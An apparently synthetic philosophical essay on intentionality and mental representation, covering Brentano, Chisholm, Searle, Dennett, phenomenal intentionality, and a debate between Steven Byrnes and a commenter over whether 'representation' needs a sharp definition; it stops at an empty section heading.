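# Are representation and aboutness fundamental in theories of mind and machine learning?

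## What does it mean to say that one thing is about another?

Some things are about other things. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, give the examples of a belief about icebergs and a book about Paris; icebergs and Paris themselves are not about anything. This property is called aboutness. Philosophers also call it intentionality, from a Latin verb for pointing or aiming. That word misleads newcomers, because intending is only one of many mental states that have aboutness. Remembering milk or dreading it is about the milk just as much as intending to buy it is.

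The modern discussion of aboutness goes back to 1874, when the philosopher and psychologist Franz Brentano used it to distinguish minds from everything physical. Cognitive scientists now use aboutness to explain how a person, an animal or an artificial system performs a task. According to *Mental Representation* (Martínez, 2025), they posit parts inside the system, called representations, that stand for things, often things outside it, and they explain how the system performs the task by what it does with these parts. How much such an explanation achieves depends on what it means for one thing to stand for another.

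*Intentionality* (Speaks, 2007) uses the example of a street map of South Bend, Indiana. A resident might think about one of the streets on it. The map shows the street as a black line that runs up to a curving blue stripe, the St. Joseph River. In the resident's head there is presumably some pattern of neural activity. The ink and the neural activity are vehicles, the physical things that represent the street. Their content is the way they represent the street as being, for instance as ending at the river. The street itself is the referent, the thing that the map and the thought pick out.

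Vehicle, content and referent can vary separately. If a printer reissues the map in red, the vehicle changes but the content stays the same. If the city extends the street over a new bridge, the referent changes, but the old map still shows the street ending at the water. Two different contents can also have the same referents. In an example Speaks adapts from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, all the animals that have hearts also have kidneys, and vice versa, but saying that Dolly the sheep has a heart is different from saying that she has a kidney.

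Researchers have a practical reason to distinguish vehicles from contents, because they often need to discuss an internal state before they know what it represents, or whether it represents anything. Martínez notes that they usually tell vehicles apart by their effects on later processing. A neuroscientist can therefore be sure that a pattern of firing exists and drives behaviour without having a settled view of its content. Writers distinguish content from referent less consistently. Martínez uses "content" for whatever a representation represents, which doesn't separate the two. Speaks does separate them, which is useful for names like "Zeus" that have a content but no referent.

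### Four things a theory has to explain

Beliefs, like maps, can be wrong, and any account of aboutness has to allow for that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* draws on a contrast from Paul Grice, a philosopher of language. Smoke means fire in the sense that there is no smoke without fire, but anyone can shout "fire" in a building that is not burning. A thought must therefore be able to refer to something even when it is wrong about it, sometimes very wrong. Demski (2023), in *Teleosemantics!*, imagines a blindfolded person in Paris who believes they are in London and has a detailed mental map of their surroundings, all of it wrong. If a map's content were simply whatever the map fits best, it is hard to see how one that fits this badly could still have a definite content. A defender of best fit can answer that the person's years of accurate beliefs keep the interpretation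 fixed, but Demski doubts that those beliefs must outweigh the errors.

Representations can also lack a referent. Children believe in Santa Claus and people once believed in Poseidon. Neither exists, yet these are different beliefs. Ordinary relations require both things to exist. If Cleopatra kissed Caesar, both of them existed, but if someone thinks of Poseidon, only the thinker has to exist. Brentano suggested that aboutness might be merely "quasi-relational". Dennett and Haugeland deny that a belief about Poseidon is really about an idea in the believer's mind. Someone who wants a two-ton diamond does not want the idea of one, since they already have that, and the belief that London is crowded is about the city, not anybody's idea of it. A minority of philosophers, following Alexius Meinong, accept that there are objects which do not exist and say that thoughts can be about them, but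 most are unwilling to accept such objects.

A person can have two representations of one thing without knowing it. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are both names for Venus. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the case, Ava sees Venus and believes that Hesperus is shining, but she does not believe that Phosphorus is shining because she thinks Phosphorus is another planet. She is ignorant but not irrational. Yet if her belief were only a relation between her and Venus, she would have to believe and not believe the same thing. The logician Gottlob Frege answered in 1892 that each name has both a referent and a sense, which is a way of presenting the referent. Ava's two names present one planet in two ways. Similarly, a cartographer who does not know that a city renamed a street may list it in a map's index under both names.

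One drawback of Frege's solution is that it bases a theory of words on a fact about minds. *How To Get About* (2024) argues that he should not have done this. Two sentences can mean the same and still cause different beliefs in a listener because they contain different words, so Ava's predicament need not show that the names differ in meaning. The paper also proposes that aboutness in thought and aboutness in language are independent, and that theories keep failing because philosophers look for a single kind. It defers the question of how people then manage to put their thoughts into words, which is a large gap. Still, nearly everyone in this field moves freely between maps, sentences and brains when discussing aboutness, and so assumes that the paper is wrong.

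The last feature is direction. A map is about a city, but the city is not about the map. Matching alone can't explain this, because if the map matches the city, the city also matches the map. Mutual information, the standard measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, is symmetric in the same way: for a map M and a city C, I(M; C) = I(C; M). Demski suggests that the direction comes from optimisation, since a mapmaker adjusts the map to fit the city without changing the city. An architect's plan complicates this, because builders change the street to fit the plan, yet the plan still represents the street.

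### Where the map gets its aboutness

The black line is about a street because people drew it to stand for one and use it that way. Its aboutness is derived, meaning that it comes from something that already has aboutness, here the beliefs and intentions of mapmakers and map users. Many philosophers hold that thoughts have original aboutness, which does not come from other aboutness, and that words, charts and gas gauges get theirs from thoughts. Speaks outlines a well-developed version of this view, due to Grice. On this account, what an expression means in a community depends on what its speakers mean by it, which in turn depends on the beliefs they intend to produce in their audience. Critics object that people also use language in private thought, where there is no audience.

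Dennett illustrates derived aboutness with the coin mechanism of an American drinks machine, which goes into the same state when a customer inserts a quarter or a well-made slug. Only the intentions of its builders and users make it a quarter-detector that sometimes errs rather than a quarter-or-slug detector that never does. If a new owner chooses it for a machine in Panama, where the quarter-balboa had the same weight and dimensions as a U.S. quarter, the U.S. quarter counts as the slug, even though nothing inside the mechanism has changed.

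Aboutness is intrinsic if it does not depend on anyone's interpretation. Writers often treat "intrinsic" and "original" as the same word, and Van Moer blames misunderstandings of this sort for obscuring the long argument between Dennett and the philosopher John Searle. The two properties can come apart. Suppose engineers build a lander to detect ice on a distant moon, and then everyone who knew of it dies. The lander's ice signal owes its aboutness to the engineers, so it is derived, but it is arguably still about ice with nobody left to interpret it. Or suppose that a person's beliefs are whatever an ideal interpreter would ascribe to her. No actual mind confers that content, so it is original, and it depends on interpretation all the same. Van Moer adds that aboutness can be partly intrinsic and partly relative to an observer. (Intrinsic, in this sense, does not mean "inside the head".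 A thought could owe its content to its causal history in the outside world and still need no interpreter.)

Dennett denies that there is any original aboutness. In an extended version of the article with Haugeland, he compares a written shopping list with one that the shopper remembers, and argues that whatever stores the items in the brain has exactly the same status as the trails of ink. Adams and Aizawa reply in *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006). They find four claims in a related paper of Dennett's and argue that he establishes none of them for thoughts. Two of the claims are that humans have only derived aboutness and that there is no distinction between original and derived aboutness. These are hard to reconcile, since without the distinction nobody could have *only* the derived kind. The shopping list example does show that memory and paper can do the same job, but the shopper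 reads the paper, and it is not obvious who reads the memory.

### Who reads the map in the head?

People often explain belief by saying that the mind contains a map of the world. Demski thinks the comparison is useful but hides a regress. A paper map has meaning because a reader takes its marks to stand for streets, which already involves having beliefs. If those beliefs are maps too, they need their own reader, a little person in the head, whose beliefs need another reader, and so on. The regress never explains how a mark comes to mean something.

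Guest and Martin, in *Are Neurocognitive Representations 'Small Cakes'?*, find the same regress in current neuroscience. Since the psychologist Edward Tolman's work in the 1940s, researchers have proposed that rats and people navigate by a "cognitive map". They point to cells in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, that fire whenever an animal enters a particular part of an enclosure, whatever direction it comes from. Guest and Martin do not dispute that the cells fire this way, but they object that the scientist who correlates the firing with the animal's position is the one reading the map, and that nobody has explained what reads it in the rat. They make the same objection to artificial intelligence, where people supply labels and feedback and then present the result as the work of a machine.

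There may still be maps in the head, because the regress only rules out explaining them by a reader who already understands them. One way to stop the regress is to replace the reader with a user, a mechanism that takes in the state and steers the animal without any beliefs about what the state stands for. Martínez's tree rings have no user. A botanist can work out a tree's age from its rings, but nothing in the tree uses them, so they represent nothing to the tree. The user of a cognitive map would have to connect positions on the map with landmarks that the animal can perceive, and then plan a route. Guest and Martin think that researchers have yet to find such mechanisms. Even if researchers find them, a theory must still explain what makes one use correct and another a mistake. Otherwise we couldn't say that the rat's map had been misused, just as we couldn't say that the coin mechanism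 had accepted the wrong coin before anyone decided which coins it was for.

### Three meanings of "fundamental"

Someone who calls aboutness fundamental may mean that it is a basic ingredient of reality, which no facts of another kind could explain. Speaks quotes the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who disagreed. Fodor expected that when physicists finished their list of ultimate properties, it would include spin and charge but not aboutness, because "intentionality simply doesn't go that deep". People who think of aboutness as a useful high-level description agree with him on this point. Aboutness could still be real without being on the list, as traffic jams are.

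A weaker claim is that aboutness is real and determinate but reduces to simpler facts. In Fodor's words, "If aboutness is real, it must really be something else." Perhaps some combination of causes and functions is what makes a state be about horses, whether or not anyone can find this out. This claim is compatible with original aboutness, because a thought that does not get its aboutness from the aboutness of something else may still get it from simpler facts that involve none.

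Those who see aboutness as only a useful description disagree with Fodor about whether beliefs have determinate content. Dennett imagines that someone takes a man called Jones to a planet of schmorses, animals that only trained biologists with special apparatus can tell from horses. Jones looks at one, and the question is whether he falsely believes that he sees a horse or truly believes that he sees a schmorse. Fodor's side holds that there is an answer, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett treats Jones like the coin mechanism on its first day in Panama. He thinks one can describe Jones's history and what his states are now for, but there is no further fact about which belief Jones has.

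In *Reference*, Chapman takes the descriptive view further and writes that "aboutness is something we do together". The name "Samantha" reliably picks out one dog because her owner fixes a tag to her collar and a vet implants a chip. A bank ties a database record to a customer through identity checks that are never perfectly reliable. Chapman expects a loose family of practices rather than a unified theory. This explains well how names and records keep referring to the same things. It is less convincing as an account of all aboutness, since the owner has to see and recognise the dog before tagging her, and that recognition doesn't depend on a tag.

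The remaining claim, about method, is that a theory of mind must start from aboutness and must settle, for every state, whether it is about something and, if so, what. One can reject this and still think that aboutness reduces to simpler facts, because those facts may leave some cases open, just as facts about hair leave it open whether certain men are bald. Martínez reports wide agreement that river pebbles don't represent anything and that some of the activity in the brain's visual pathway probably does. Researchers disagree about many cases in between, such as the alarm calls of vervet monkeys and chemical signalling in bacteria, and the descriptive view can leave these cases unsettled.

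The first question is whether a theory of mind has to settle, in every case, whether one thing is about another. It comes first because dropping that requirement would make every other task easier. The next questions are whether aboutness could be a basic feature of the world and, if it is not, whether information, causes and functions can produce it. Accidental maps, hallucinations and vague impressions are hard cases for the answers, because each resembles representation in some respects but not in others. Researchers can study the same problem experimentally in trained neural networks. They can record and alter a network's internal states, but they still have to decide whether "represents" describes a fact about those states or an interpretation that people add.

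## Does a theory of mind need a sharp fact about what represents what?

In 2024 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about how the brain learns, published a series of blog posts on why people think of themselves as having awareness and free will. In the comments on the second post, *Intuitive Self-Models 2: Conscious Awareness*, a reader called cubefox asked whether the theory was supposed to explain aboutness. To be aware of something is to have a mental state about it, and cubefox did not see how a cortex could be about anything when other physical objects seem not to be. Byrnes replied that he had no general theory of aboutness and that cubefox was wrong to want one. They agree on most of the facts but disagree about whether a theory of mind has to say what every state is about.

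### How a learned model comes to match the world

Byrnes starts with a thing in the world, T, such as a washing machine. Light and sound from T cause sensory inputs, S, in a person's eyes and ears. The brain runs a predictive learning algorithm, L, which keeps adjusting a model so that it predicts S better. The result is a trained model, M. L has access to T only through S. But a model will be good at predicting what the person sees and hears next if it has parts that correspond to the drum, the door and the water and affect one another as the real parts do. L therefore often produces an M with some part that resembles T.

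This explains the match between M and T without using aboutness. Byrnes argues that if part of M closely resembles T, coincidence is an astronomically less likely explanation than L. He sets aside the question of what to say if the resemblance were a coincidence, although a map made by accident is a standard test for theories of representation.

A learned model doesn't always resemble the thing it models. In the first post of the series, *Preliminaries*, Byrnes calls a model "veridical" to the extent that its properties correspond in a straightforward way to properties of the thing modelled. His model of his sock is quite veridical. Aristotle's model of the sun, a smooth body attached to a rotating transparent sphere, mostly wasn't veridical. Many people have an intuitive model in which the moon follows them as they walk, and they keep it even after learning that the moon doesn't. Byrnes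 says he has no rigorous definition of "veridical".

cubefox kept asking what makes something a representation, and Byrnes answered by describing a central case, a map of London, with three marks. The map has many features that correspond to features of London. It has them because of an optimisation process that tends to produce such a match, such as a cartographer trying to draw London accurately. And the map is useful for getting around London. Predictive learning is also an optimisation process of this kind, so a trained model can have all three marks. Byrnes's concept of a sock matches socks in thousands of ways (they go on feet, they stretch). He acquired it by learning from real socks, and it becomes active when he looks at socks and helps him predict what he will see. He thinks it is plain common sense to say that such a concept corresponds to socks.

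Other states have only some of the marks, and Byrnes compares them to viruses. A cat is alive and a rock isn't, but he considers it a waste of time to argue whether a virus is "really" alive. A biologist can describe how a virus copies itself inside a cell without settling that question. Byrnes treats the sock concept as a clear case of correspondence and a hallucinated ghost as a clear case of its absence. He puts vague impressions, hearsay, habits and partly correct ideas in between, along with variables in a trained model that help it predict in some indirect, hard-to-interpret way.

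Byrnes recommends using more words to describe the cases in between. If someone asks whether chess is a sport, one can say how it is and isn't like a sport, and then there is nothing left to find out. Similarly, if a person has a concept that captures how an algorithm behaves but pictures the algorithm as a spirit floating in the room, Byrnes would say that the concept matches the algorithm's behaviour and that the parts about a spirit and its location match nothing. He concludes that aboutness is a category like any other, useful in clear cases but unfit to be a bedrock principle, and says that the theory cubefox is looking for doesn't exist.

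### Words, fists and diaries

cubefox replied that maps are not especially central cases of representation. Suppose a local gives a driver directions and uses his right fist to stand for the gas station and his left fist for the next intersection. The fist doesn't resemble a gas station, and neither do the words "gas station", but both represent one. A stone can likewise replace a missing chess piece. Nor does a representation have to be useful to its audience. The fist stands for the gas station even if the driver misunderstands, and someone who keeps a diary in code is trying to make it useless to other people. (It may still be useful to the diarist, so this example shows less than the fist does.) cubefox accepts something like the second mark. Random marks represent nothing, so some kind of optimisation seems necessary, but only for things like maps and pictures does it have to aim at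 resemblance.

These examples would refute a definition, but Byrnes wasn't offering one. A central case can have features that other cases lack, as a typical bird can fly and a penguin can't. But the name "London" represents London as clearly as any map does, so words aren't marginal cases, and a close match can't be what makes a case clear. Byrnes could reply that words and fists have derived aboutness, and that his marks apply to the thoughts from which they derive it. I think this would answer the fist example. It would not account for thoughts that pick something out without resembling it, such as a thought about whatever is inside a closed suitcase.

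The degree of match also cannot settle what an inaccurate model is about, as with Demski's blindfolded person in Paris. Aristotle's model of the sun might have fitted a lamp on a turning glass globe much better than it fitted the sun. Byrnes himself says in *Preliminaries* that one must first ask what his concept of a sorting algorithm is supposed to be a veridical model *of*. His account contains a possible answer, which is that Aristotle's model was of the sun because sunlight caused the inputs that shaped it. But that is the beginning of a causal theory of aboutness. Byrnes can rely on such a theory without making it precise, just as he can talk about socks without defining "sock", but he still needs it to give roughly the right answer in ordinary cases.

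### Counterexamples and borderline cases

Byrnes included the Gettier problem in his list of unclear cases, and cubefox objected. In *Primitive Concepts*, the philosopher David Chalmers summarises a traditional view that most ordinary concepts can be defined in more basic terms. For example, a bachelor is an unmarried man, and knowledge is justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier described cases that fit this definition of knowledge but do not seem to be knowledge. Suppose a woman looks at a station clock that has always been reliable and concludes that it is ten past four. She is right, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Her belief is true and she has good reason for it, yet most people would say she doesn't know the time.

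They wouldn't say that she half knows it. cubefox argues that this is a counterexample, a case where the definition clearly applies and the word clearly doesn't. In a borderline case, the word itself applies only partly, as "sport" does to chess. A counterexample gives a theorist a reason to change the definition, but a borderline case may not, since a good definition of a vague word should leave the same cases open that the word does. According to cubefox, a random generator that happens to print the name "Eliezer Yudkowsky" has clearly not referred to anyone. If so, the string is a counterexample to the idea that matching is enough, and Byrnes was wrong to group such cases with viruses. Byrnes does not share the intuition about an accidental map. He said that he didn't understand the question and asked cubefox to rephrase it without the word "representation".

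cubefox added that even real vagueness need not prevent a definition. "Unmarried man" is a good definition of "bachelor", although it can be unclear what counts as a marriage and when a boy becomes a man. "Bachelor" is simply vague in the same places. The same could be true of aboutness. Suppose that a state represents whatever its mechanism evolved to detect. Evolution is gradual, so some mechanisms would be only partway to having such a function, and there might be no answer as to whether their states represented anything. The theory could be correct all the same. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that unclear cases rule out a general theory.

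cubefox was on weaker ground in claiming that "representation" isn't very vague and that the discussion had turned up no borderline cases. Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, surveyed 736 neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers. Respondents read short descriptions of experiments that recorded the brain's response to pictures, for instance of faces. They then rated how far they agreed with six ways of describing the response, among them that it represented the faces, was about them, carried information about them or merely responded to them. Across four studies the researchers varied the descriptions. The recording came from one neuron or from a whole brain area, the area responded only to faces or also to houses, and some respondents learned that the area was part of a wider network. In the last study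 an area that responded to faces responded once to a house, and respondents judged whether this was an error.

Respondents were unsure which kinds of brain activity involved representations, and they preferred causal descriptions such as "responding to". The disciplines differed little. This is evidence against cubefox's view, since respondents use the word "representation" at work. It isn't conclusive, though. The word may be vague, or the descriptions may have left out the fact that would settle the matter. A doctor may be unable to tell from a two-line note whether a patient has measles, but that doesn't make "measles" a vague word. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to test whether the hesitation disappears as respondents learn more about what the brain does with the signal.

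Favela and Machery accept that science can progress without definitions, as research on genes and viruses did. They object that researchers do not know what follows from calling a pattern of activity a representation, and they consider reforming the concept or dropping it. Andrew Richmond (2023) replies in a commentary on the survey that this is premature, because a concept can have a legitimate role in science without sorting all brain activity into representational and non-representational. The essay *What are we talking about?* proposes a milder reform, a taxonomy that would let scientists choose more or less specific terms without committing to any theory of representation. This is close to Byrnes's advice to use more words, but it also calls for a shared vocabulary.

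### Two listings for one restaurant

Byrnes thought that he and cubefox were talking past each other. He gave the example of Google Maps having two listings, "KFC" and "Kentucky Fried Chicken", at one location. An engineer would look at the code that checks new entries for duplicates and work out why it missed this one. A philosopher might instead want a definition of "represents" that can handle two entries for one restaurant. Byrnes granted that precise definitions are useful, particularly in mathematics, but finding the definition wouldn't help anyone find the bug, or vice versa. Cubefox's puzzle was how someone can think of one man under two names without realising it. Byrnes wanted to explain this as the engineer would, by describing how the cortex checks for duplicates.

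cubefox answered that such a check can fail because a mind doesn't have full access to outside objects, but that this is not an analysis of representation. That seems right, and so does Byrnes's claim that the two projects are separate. Yet the engineer's explanation does assume something about what the listings represent. They are duplicates only if they are listings of the same restaurant. If two branches shared a building, the code would have been correct to keep both. With Google Maps this causes no difficulty, because the people who submitted the listings had a particular restaurant in mind. Nobody submits entries to a cortex. Byrnes can avoid the problem by describing the failure in causal terms: a person's encounters with one man have produced two separate sets of connections in the brain, so what she learns through one doesn't improve her predictions through the other. For many purposes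 in psychology that is all the explanation anyone needs.

They also disagreed about what kind of reasoning this is. cubefox held that scientists test explanations against observations, whereas philosophers analysing a concept test definitions against imagined cases, and that armchair reasoning about the mind has to be the philosophers' kind. Byrnes replied that one can work out what an algorithm will do by thinking through its steps, without running it, and that this is more like mathematics. cubefox pointed out that nobody has access to the brain's algorithm. Byrnes has detailed hypotheses about it, but he acknowledges that not all neuroscientists share them. His explanation of why thoughts match the world therefore depends on whether the brain learns by prediction. That doubt does not arise for an artificial network trained to predict its inputs.

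### Do unclear cases show that aboutness is not fundamental?

Byrnes infers from the unclear cases that nobody should treat aboutness as a fundamental principle. This is sound advice about method, because a theory that explains how a person learns, acts and makes mistakes is not defective if it leaves open whether some habit of hers is "about" anything. But the inference needs more argument if it is meant as a claim about what exists.

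Real categories can have blurred edges. Philosophers call a category a natural kind if it reflects how the world is divided up and not just what people find convenient. Richard Boyd proposed that many natural kinds are clusters of properties that occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. Interbreeding, for example, helps keep tigers similar. A population that is splitting in two may be neither clearly one species nor clearly two, but biologists don't conclude that species are merely a way of talking. Byrnes's three marks fit Boyd's proposal well. The optimisation process is a mechanism that makes a model match the world, and the match makes the model useful. One could therefore accept everything he says about unclear cases and still hold that representation is a natural kind. The fit doesn't prove that representation is one, because, as Magnus (2014) argues in *NK≠HPC*, being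 one of Boyd's clusters is neither necessary nor sufficient for being a natural kind.

Even a natural kind need not be basic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* treats it as a further question whether kinds are irreducible or reduce to something else, such as clusters of properties. A sharp boundary doesn't settle this question either. An atom is gold if and only if it has 79 protons, and that boundary is sharp because something simpler than gold explains what gold is. Checkmate also has a sharp boundary, and people invented it. So finding an exact rule for what represents what would not show that aboutness is basic.

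Unclear cases are some evidence against the view that aboutness is a basic ingredient of reality, like charge, because it is hard to see how a basic property could be only half present. A defender could say that the unclear cases have sharp answers which nobody knows. Some philosophers say this about all vague words. On Timothy Williamson's theory of vagueness, there is an exact height at which a person becomes tall, and no one can find out what it is. Many people find that unbelievable about tallness. Aboutness might be different, but the defender would need a reason to think so.

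### When the dispute is only about a word

Byrnes maintained that he and cubefox understood the case of the accidental map in the same way and only used the word "representation" differently. If they had a separate word for each meaning, he said, they would have nothing left to disagree about.

Chalmers develops a test of this kind in *Verbal Disputes*. A dispute is verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what a word means. In his first example, taken from William James, a man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, and people argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He passes to the north, east, south and west of it, but he is never behind it. Once everyone agrees on that, only the meaning of "go round" is left to settle. Chalmers's test is to ban the disputed word and see whether the parties can still find something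 relevant to disagree about. With the accidental map, both sides grant that the lines match the streets, that nobody drew them and that a tourist could find her way with them. By this test, Byrnes is right that their dispute is verbal. cubefox objected that it is hard to avoid the word when analysing its meaning. Chalmers agrees that words matter when language is the subject, but the answer is then mainly a discovery about language.

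The dispute becomes substantive if the parties disagree about what a property explains. Chalmers suggests listing the jobs that people want content to do and asking which properties can do them, instead of asking what semantic content is. Suppose a map "matches" London if it fits the city, and "tracks" London if it fits because some process keeps it fitting. Matching is enough to explain why a tourist finds her hotel today. If the map tracks London, we can also expect it to be corrected next year after the city closes a street. Theorists of mind can disagree in the same way about whether a state's history helps explain what an animal does, once they know how its brain is wired now. Frances Egan thinks that the internal mechanism causes the behavior and that scientists assign content for their own explanatory purposes. Her opponents think that this leaves something out, and splitting the word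 "representation" in two would not end that disagreement.

The test also changes the goal of a theory of aboutness. The philosopher Ruth Millikan bases meaning on biological function and says she is describing what meaning is, not analysing the concept. Chalmers thinks her claim would be more plausible if she dropped the question of what meaning "really is" and argued only that function can explain much of what people expect meaning to explain. He suspects that different properties will turn out to explain different parts of this. In that case Byrnes would be right that there is no single theory of the kind cubefox wants, but there could be several good theories of narrower things.

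Chalmers allows one exception to his test. Two people might agree on every other fact about mice and still disagree about whether mice are conscious. If they stop using the word "conscious", they may be unable to state their disagreement, but that doesn't show that they disagree only about a word. He calls such concepts "bedrock". A bedrock concept need not pick out a basic property, so consciousness might be a bedrock concept even if it consists entirely of physical processes. Charge might be a basic property even though the concept of charge isn't bedrock, since one can restate any dispute about charge as a dispute about how particles behave. Chalmers does not think "semantic" is a bedrock term, but he expects that some philosophers would count the concept of a state with aboutness as bedrock.

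In Dennett's example of Jones on the planet of schmorses, Fodor and Dennett could agree about everything that has happened to Jones and everything he is disposed to do, and still disagree about whether he believes that he sees a horse. The dispute would be more than verbal if Fodor could name something about Jones that his answer explains and Dennett's description does not. Otherwise Fodor would have to say that the concept of belief is bedrock, though he could still hold that belief reduces to simpler facts. Unclear cases won't decide between the two views, because both allow for cases that nobody can settle.

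## Could aboutness be a basic feature of the world?

Primitivists about aboutness think that nothing simpler explains it. Few people defend this view outright. Most of the case for it comes from writers who were arguing for other claims: that aboutness distinguishes the mental from the non-mental, that talk of belief can't be translated into other terms, or that words get their aboutness from minds, which have it independently. Each of these claims could be true even if aboutness reduces to simpler features.

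### Brentano's mark of the mental

Brentano wanted psychology to be a science separate from philosophy and physiology, so he needed a feature that everything psychology studies has and nothing physics studies has. In 1874 he proposed that every mental phenomenon contains an object. When we judge, we affirm or deny something, and when we desire, we desire something. He called this "intentional inexistence". Crane explains in *Brentano on intentionality* that "inexistence" here means that the object exists *in* the mental act, not that it doesn't exist.

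By "physical phenomena" Brentano meant appearances such as colours, sounds and warmth, not objects such as tables and atoms. He believed that a real world caused these appearances, but that science could study only the appearances. So his distinction between mental and physical phenomena falls within experience, for example between hearing and the sound heard. Crane adds that Brentano did not use it to refute physicalism, the view that everything is physical.

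By 1911 Brentano had come to regard aboutness as only "quasi-relational". This makes it harder to say what a primitivist should take as basic. If thinking of Poseidon is not a relation to Poseidon, the basic feature might be a property of the thinker alone.

According to *Brentano's Mind*, a review of Mark Textor's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Textor finds it implausible that aboutness is the mark of the mental, but he still counts Brentano as a primitivist. Even if aboutness did perfectly distinguish the mental from everything else, that would not prove it is basic. Metabolism distinguishes living things from rocks, for example, but chemists can explain it in more basic terms.

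### Chisholm's search for a paraphrase

The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm, in *Perceiving* (1957), turned Brentano's claim into one about language. He called a sentence intentional if it passes any of three tests. "Diogenes looked for an honest man" passes the first because neither it nor its denial implies anything about whether honest men exist. ("Diogenes sits in his tub" fails because it implies that there is a tub.) "James believes there are tigers in India" passes another because neither it nor its denial settles whether there are tigers in India. A sentence passes the remaining test if replacing a name or description with another for the same thing can change whether the sentence is true. In 1944 most Americans knew that Eisenhower was in command, but they did not know that the man who would succeed Truman was in command, even though Eisenhower was that man.

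*Chisholm on Brentano's thesis* argues that no intentional sentence about psychology is equivalent to a non-intentional one. This is more plausible than the claim that only psychological sentences are intentional, since people do say things like "The cash register knows that 7 and 5 are 12," though one can restate that as a remark about which keys produce which slip. Chisholm also ruled out an easy way to avoid intentional sentences about psychology. Instead of saying that a man takes something to be a deer, one could say that his "perceptual environment is deer-inclusive". That sentence passes none of the tests for intentionality, but it uses a term that nobody needs for describing anything except minds.

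He then tried to do for belief what he had done for the cash register. One might start from speech and say that a man believes that there are unicorns if he is disposed to utter sentences containing a word that refers to unicorns. This requires a definition of "refers". Rudolf Carnap had proposed, roughly, that a word applies to whatever meets the condition under which the speaker is willing to use it. Suppose that Karl, who speaks German, mistakes a fox for a dog and says yes when someone asks "Hund?" On Carnap's definition, the fox falls under Karl's word for dogs. Counting only what prompts the word more often than not doesn't help. If Karl has thought he saw a unicorn just once, and it was a horse, then his word for unicorns applies to horses. One could say instead that Karl uses "Hund" for what he *believes* to be a dog, but this brings back the notion that the definition was supposed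 to explain.

Psychologists proposed instead that a bell is a sign of food to a dog if it affects the dog as food would. If one shared effect is enough, every stimulus is a sign of every other, since all stimuli cause neural activity. If the bell must have all the effects of food, it isn't a sign of food, because the dog doesn't eat it.

Chisholm thought expectation the most promising case for an account in terms of bodily states, but even there the account has to mention what the person perceives, believes and wants. One could say that Jones expects to meet his aunt at the railway station within twenty-five minutes if he is in a bodily state that meeting her there would satisfy, or that failing to meet her would upset. This definition fails if Jones meets his aunt but takes her for a stranger, or meets a stranger and takes her for his aunt. It also fails if he meets his aunt at the station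 while believing that he is at the bus terminal, and is surprised to see her, or if he forgets about her because something more pressing comes up.

He allowed that reinforcement and frustration might explain the simple expectations of infants and animals, and that someone might yet explain belief in terms of those expectations. Until then, he concluded, there was "some justification" for Brentano's thesis.

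### What Searle means by intrinsic

Chisholm held that words get their meaning from the attitudes of the people who use them. He quoted the philosopher John Hospers, who compared a sentence's meaning to the moon's light, which comes from the sun. John Searle applied a similar thought to computers in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He imagines sitting in a room and following English instructions for matching Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. People outside think his answers come from a native speaker, but he knows no Chinese. The symbols are about things for them but not for him. He concludes that running a program is never enough for aboutness. The standard objection is that Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the instructions and the store of symbols, and that the whole system might understand Chinese even though he doesn't.

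In the same article, Searle says that aboutness in humans and animals is "a product of causal features of the brain", and he compares it to lactation and photosynthesis. So when he calls the aboutness of thoughts intrinsic, he does not mean that nothing produces it, though people sometimes read him as a primitivist. In 1980 he leaves open which features of the brain produce it, and without knowing that, it is hard to say why a computer could not have them too.

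### Consciousness as the source

In the 1990s Searle proposed that aboutness depends on consciousness. A thought always presents its object in a particular way. A thought about Venus, for example, may present it as Hesperus or as Phosphorus. Searle argued that unconscious facts about brains or behaviour could not determine how a thought presents its object, so only states that are conscious, or that dispose someone to have conscious states, can be about anything. Philosophers have since developed this idea into a research programme. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016), its central claim is that some aboutness consists in phenomenal consciousness, the felt side of mental life, and that all other aboutness derives at least partly from this.

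Horgan and Tienson (2002) try to make the claim plausible by describing ordinary experience. Someone who sees a red pen on a table sees the red as a property of the pen, and the pen as an object at a certain distance in a room. They do not first have a bare sensation of red and then attach a meaning to it. Thinking has its own feel too. "Visiting relatives can be boring" can be about relatives who visit or about going to visit them, and hearing it one way feels different from hearing it the other way, though the sounds are the same.

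Horgan and Tienson's main argument concerns phenomenal duplicates, creatures whose experiences are exactly alike throughout their lives. Suppose that you seem to see a picture hanging crooked. A duplicate of you might be a brain in a vat, to which a computer sends the same signals that your brain receives. It too seems to see a crooked picture. Its experience is inaccurate, because it would be accurate only if there were a crooked picture in front of it. But an experience can be inaccurate only if it presents things as being a certain way. Horgan and Tienson conclude that experience alone determines this content, and that theories on which all aboutness needs a causal link to the outside world are badly wrong.

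This would make aboutness prior to reference, since the brain in the vat has aboutness without reference, but it wouldn't make aboutness irreducible. If a thought is about something *in virtue of* how it feels, then aboutness reduces to feeling. Feeling may in turn reduce to something physical, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the programme is strictly compatible even with the causal theories its members usually attack. Other members hold that certain experiences just are states with aboutness and that neither description is more basic, which makes aboutness exactly as basic as consciousness. Horgan and Tienson think that nobody can currently explain why a brain state feels the way it does, and that it is therefore also a mystery why the state is about one thing and not another.

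Much of this evidence comes from introspection, which gives different people different results. Wilson (2003), in *Intentionality and Phenomenology*, tried the experiment on himself. He thought that George Bush was president, and images of Bush on CNN accompanied the thought. He then doodled, walked about the room and had the same thought again, this time with nothing Bush-like about it. If he is right, thoughts with the same content can feel different. A defender can accept this, because several feelings might each be sufficient for one content, but then it is less clear that we recognise a content by its feel. Others agree that the two readings of the sentence about relatives feel different but attribute this to mental imagery. Bailey and Richards (2013), in *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality*, argue that experience could fix content only if the two varied together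 in a certain way, and that the examples don't establish that they do. Brie Gertler raises the possibility that a state's content gives it its feel.

### Sleeping beliefs and distant objects
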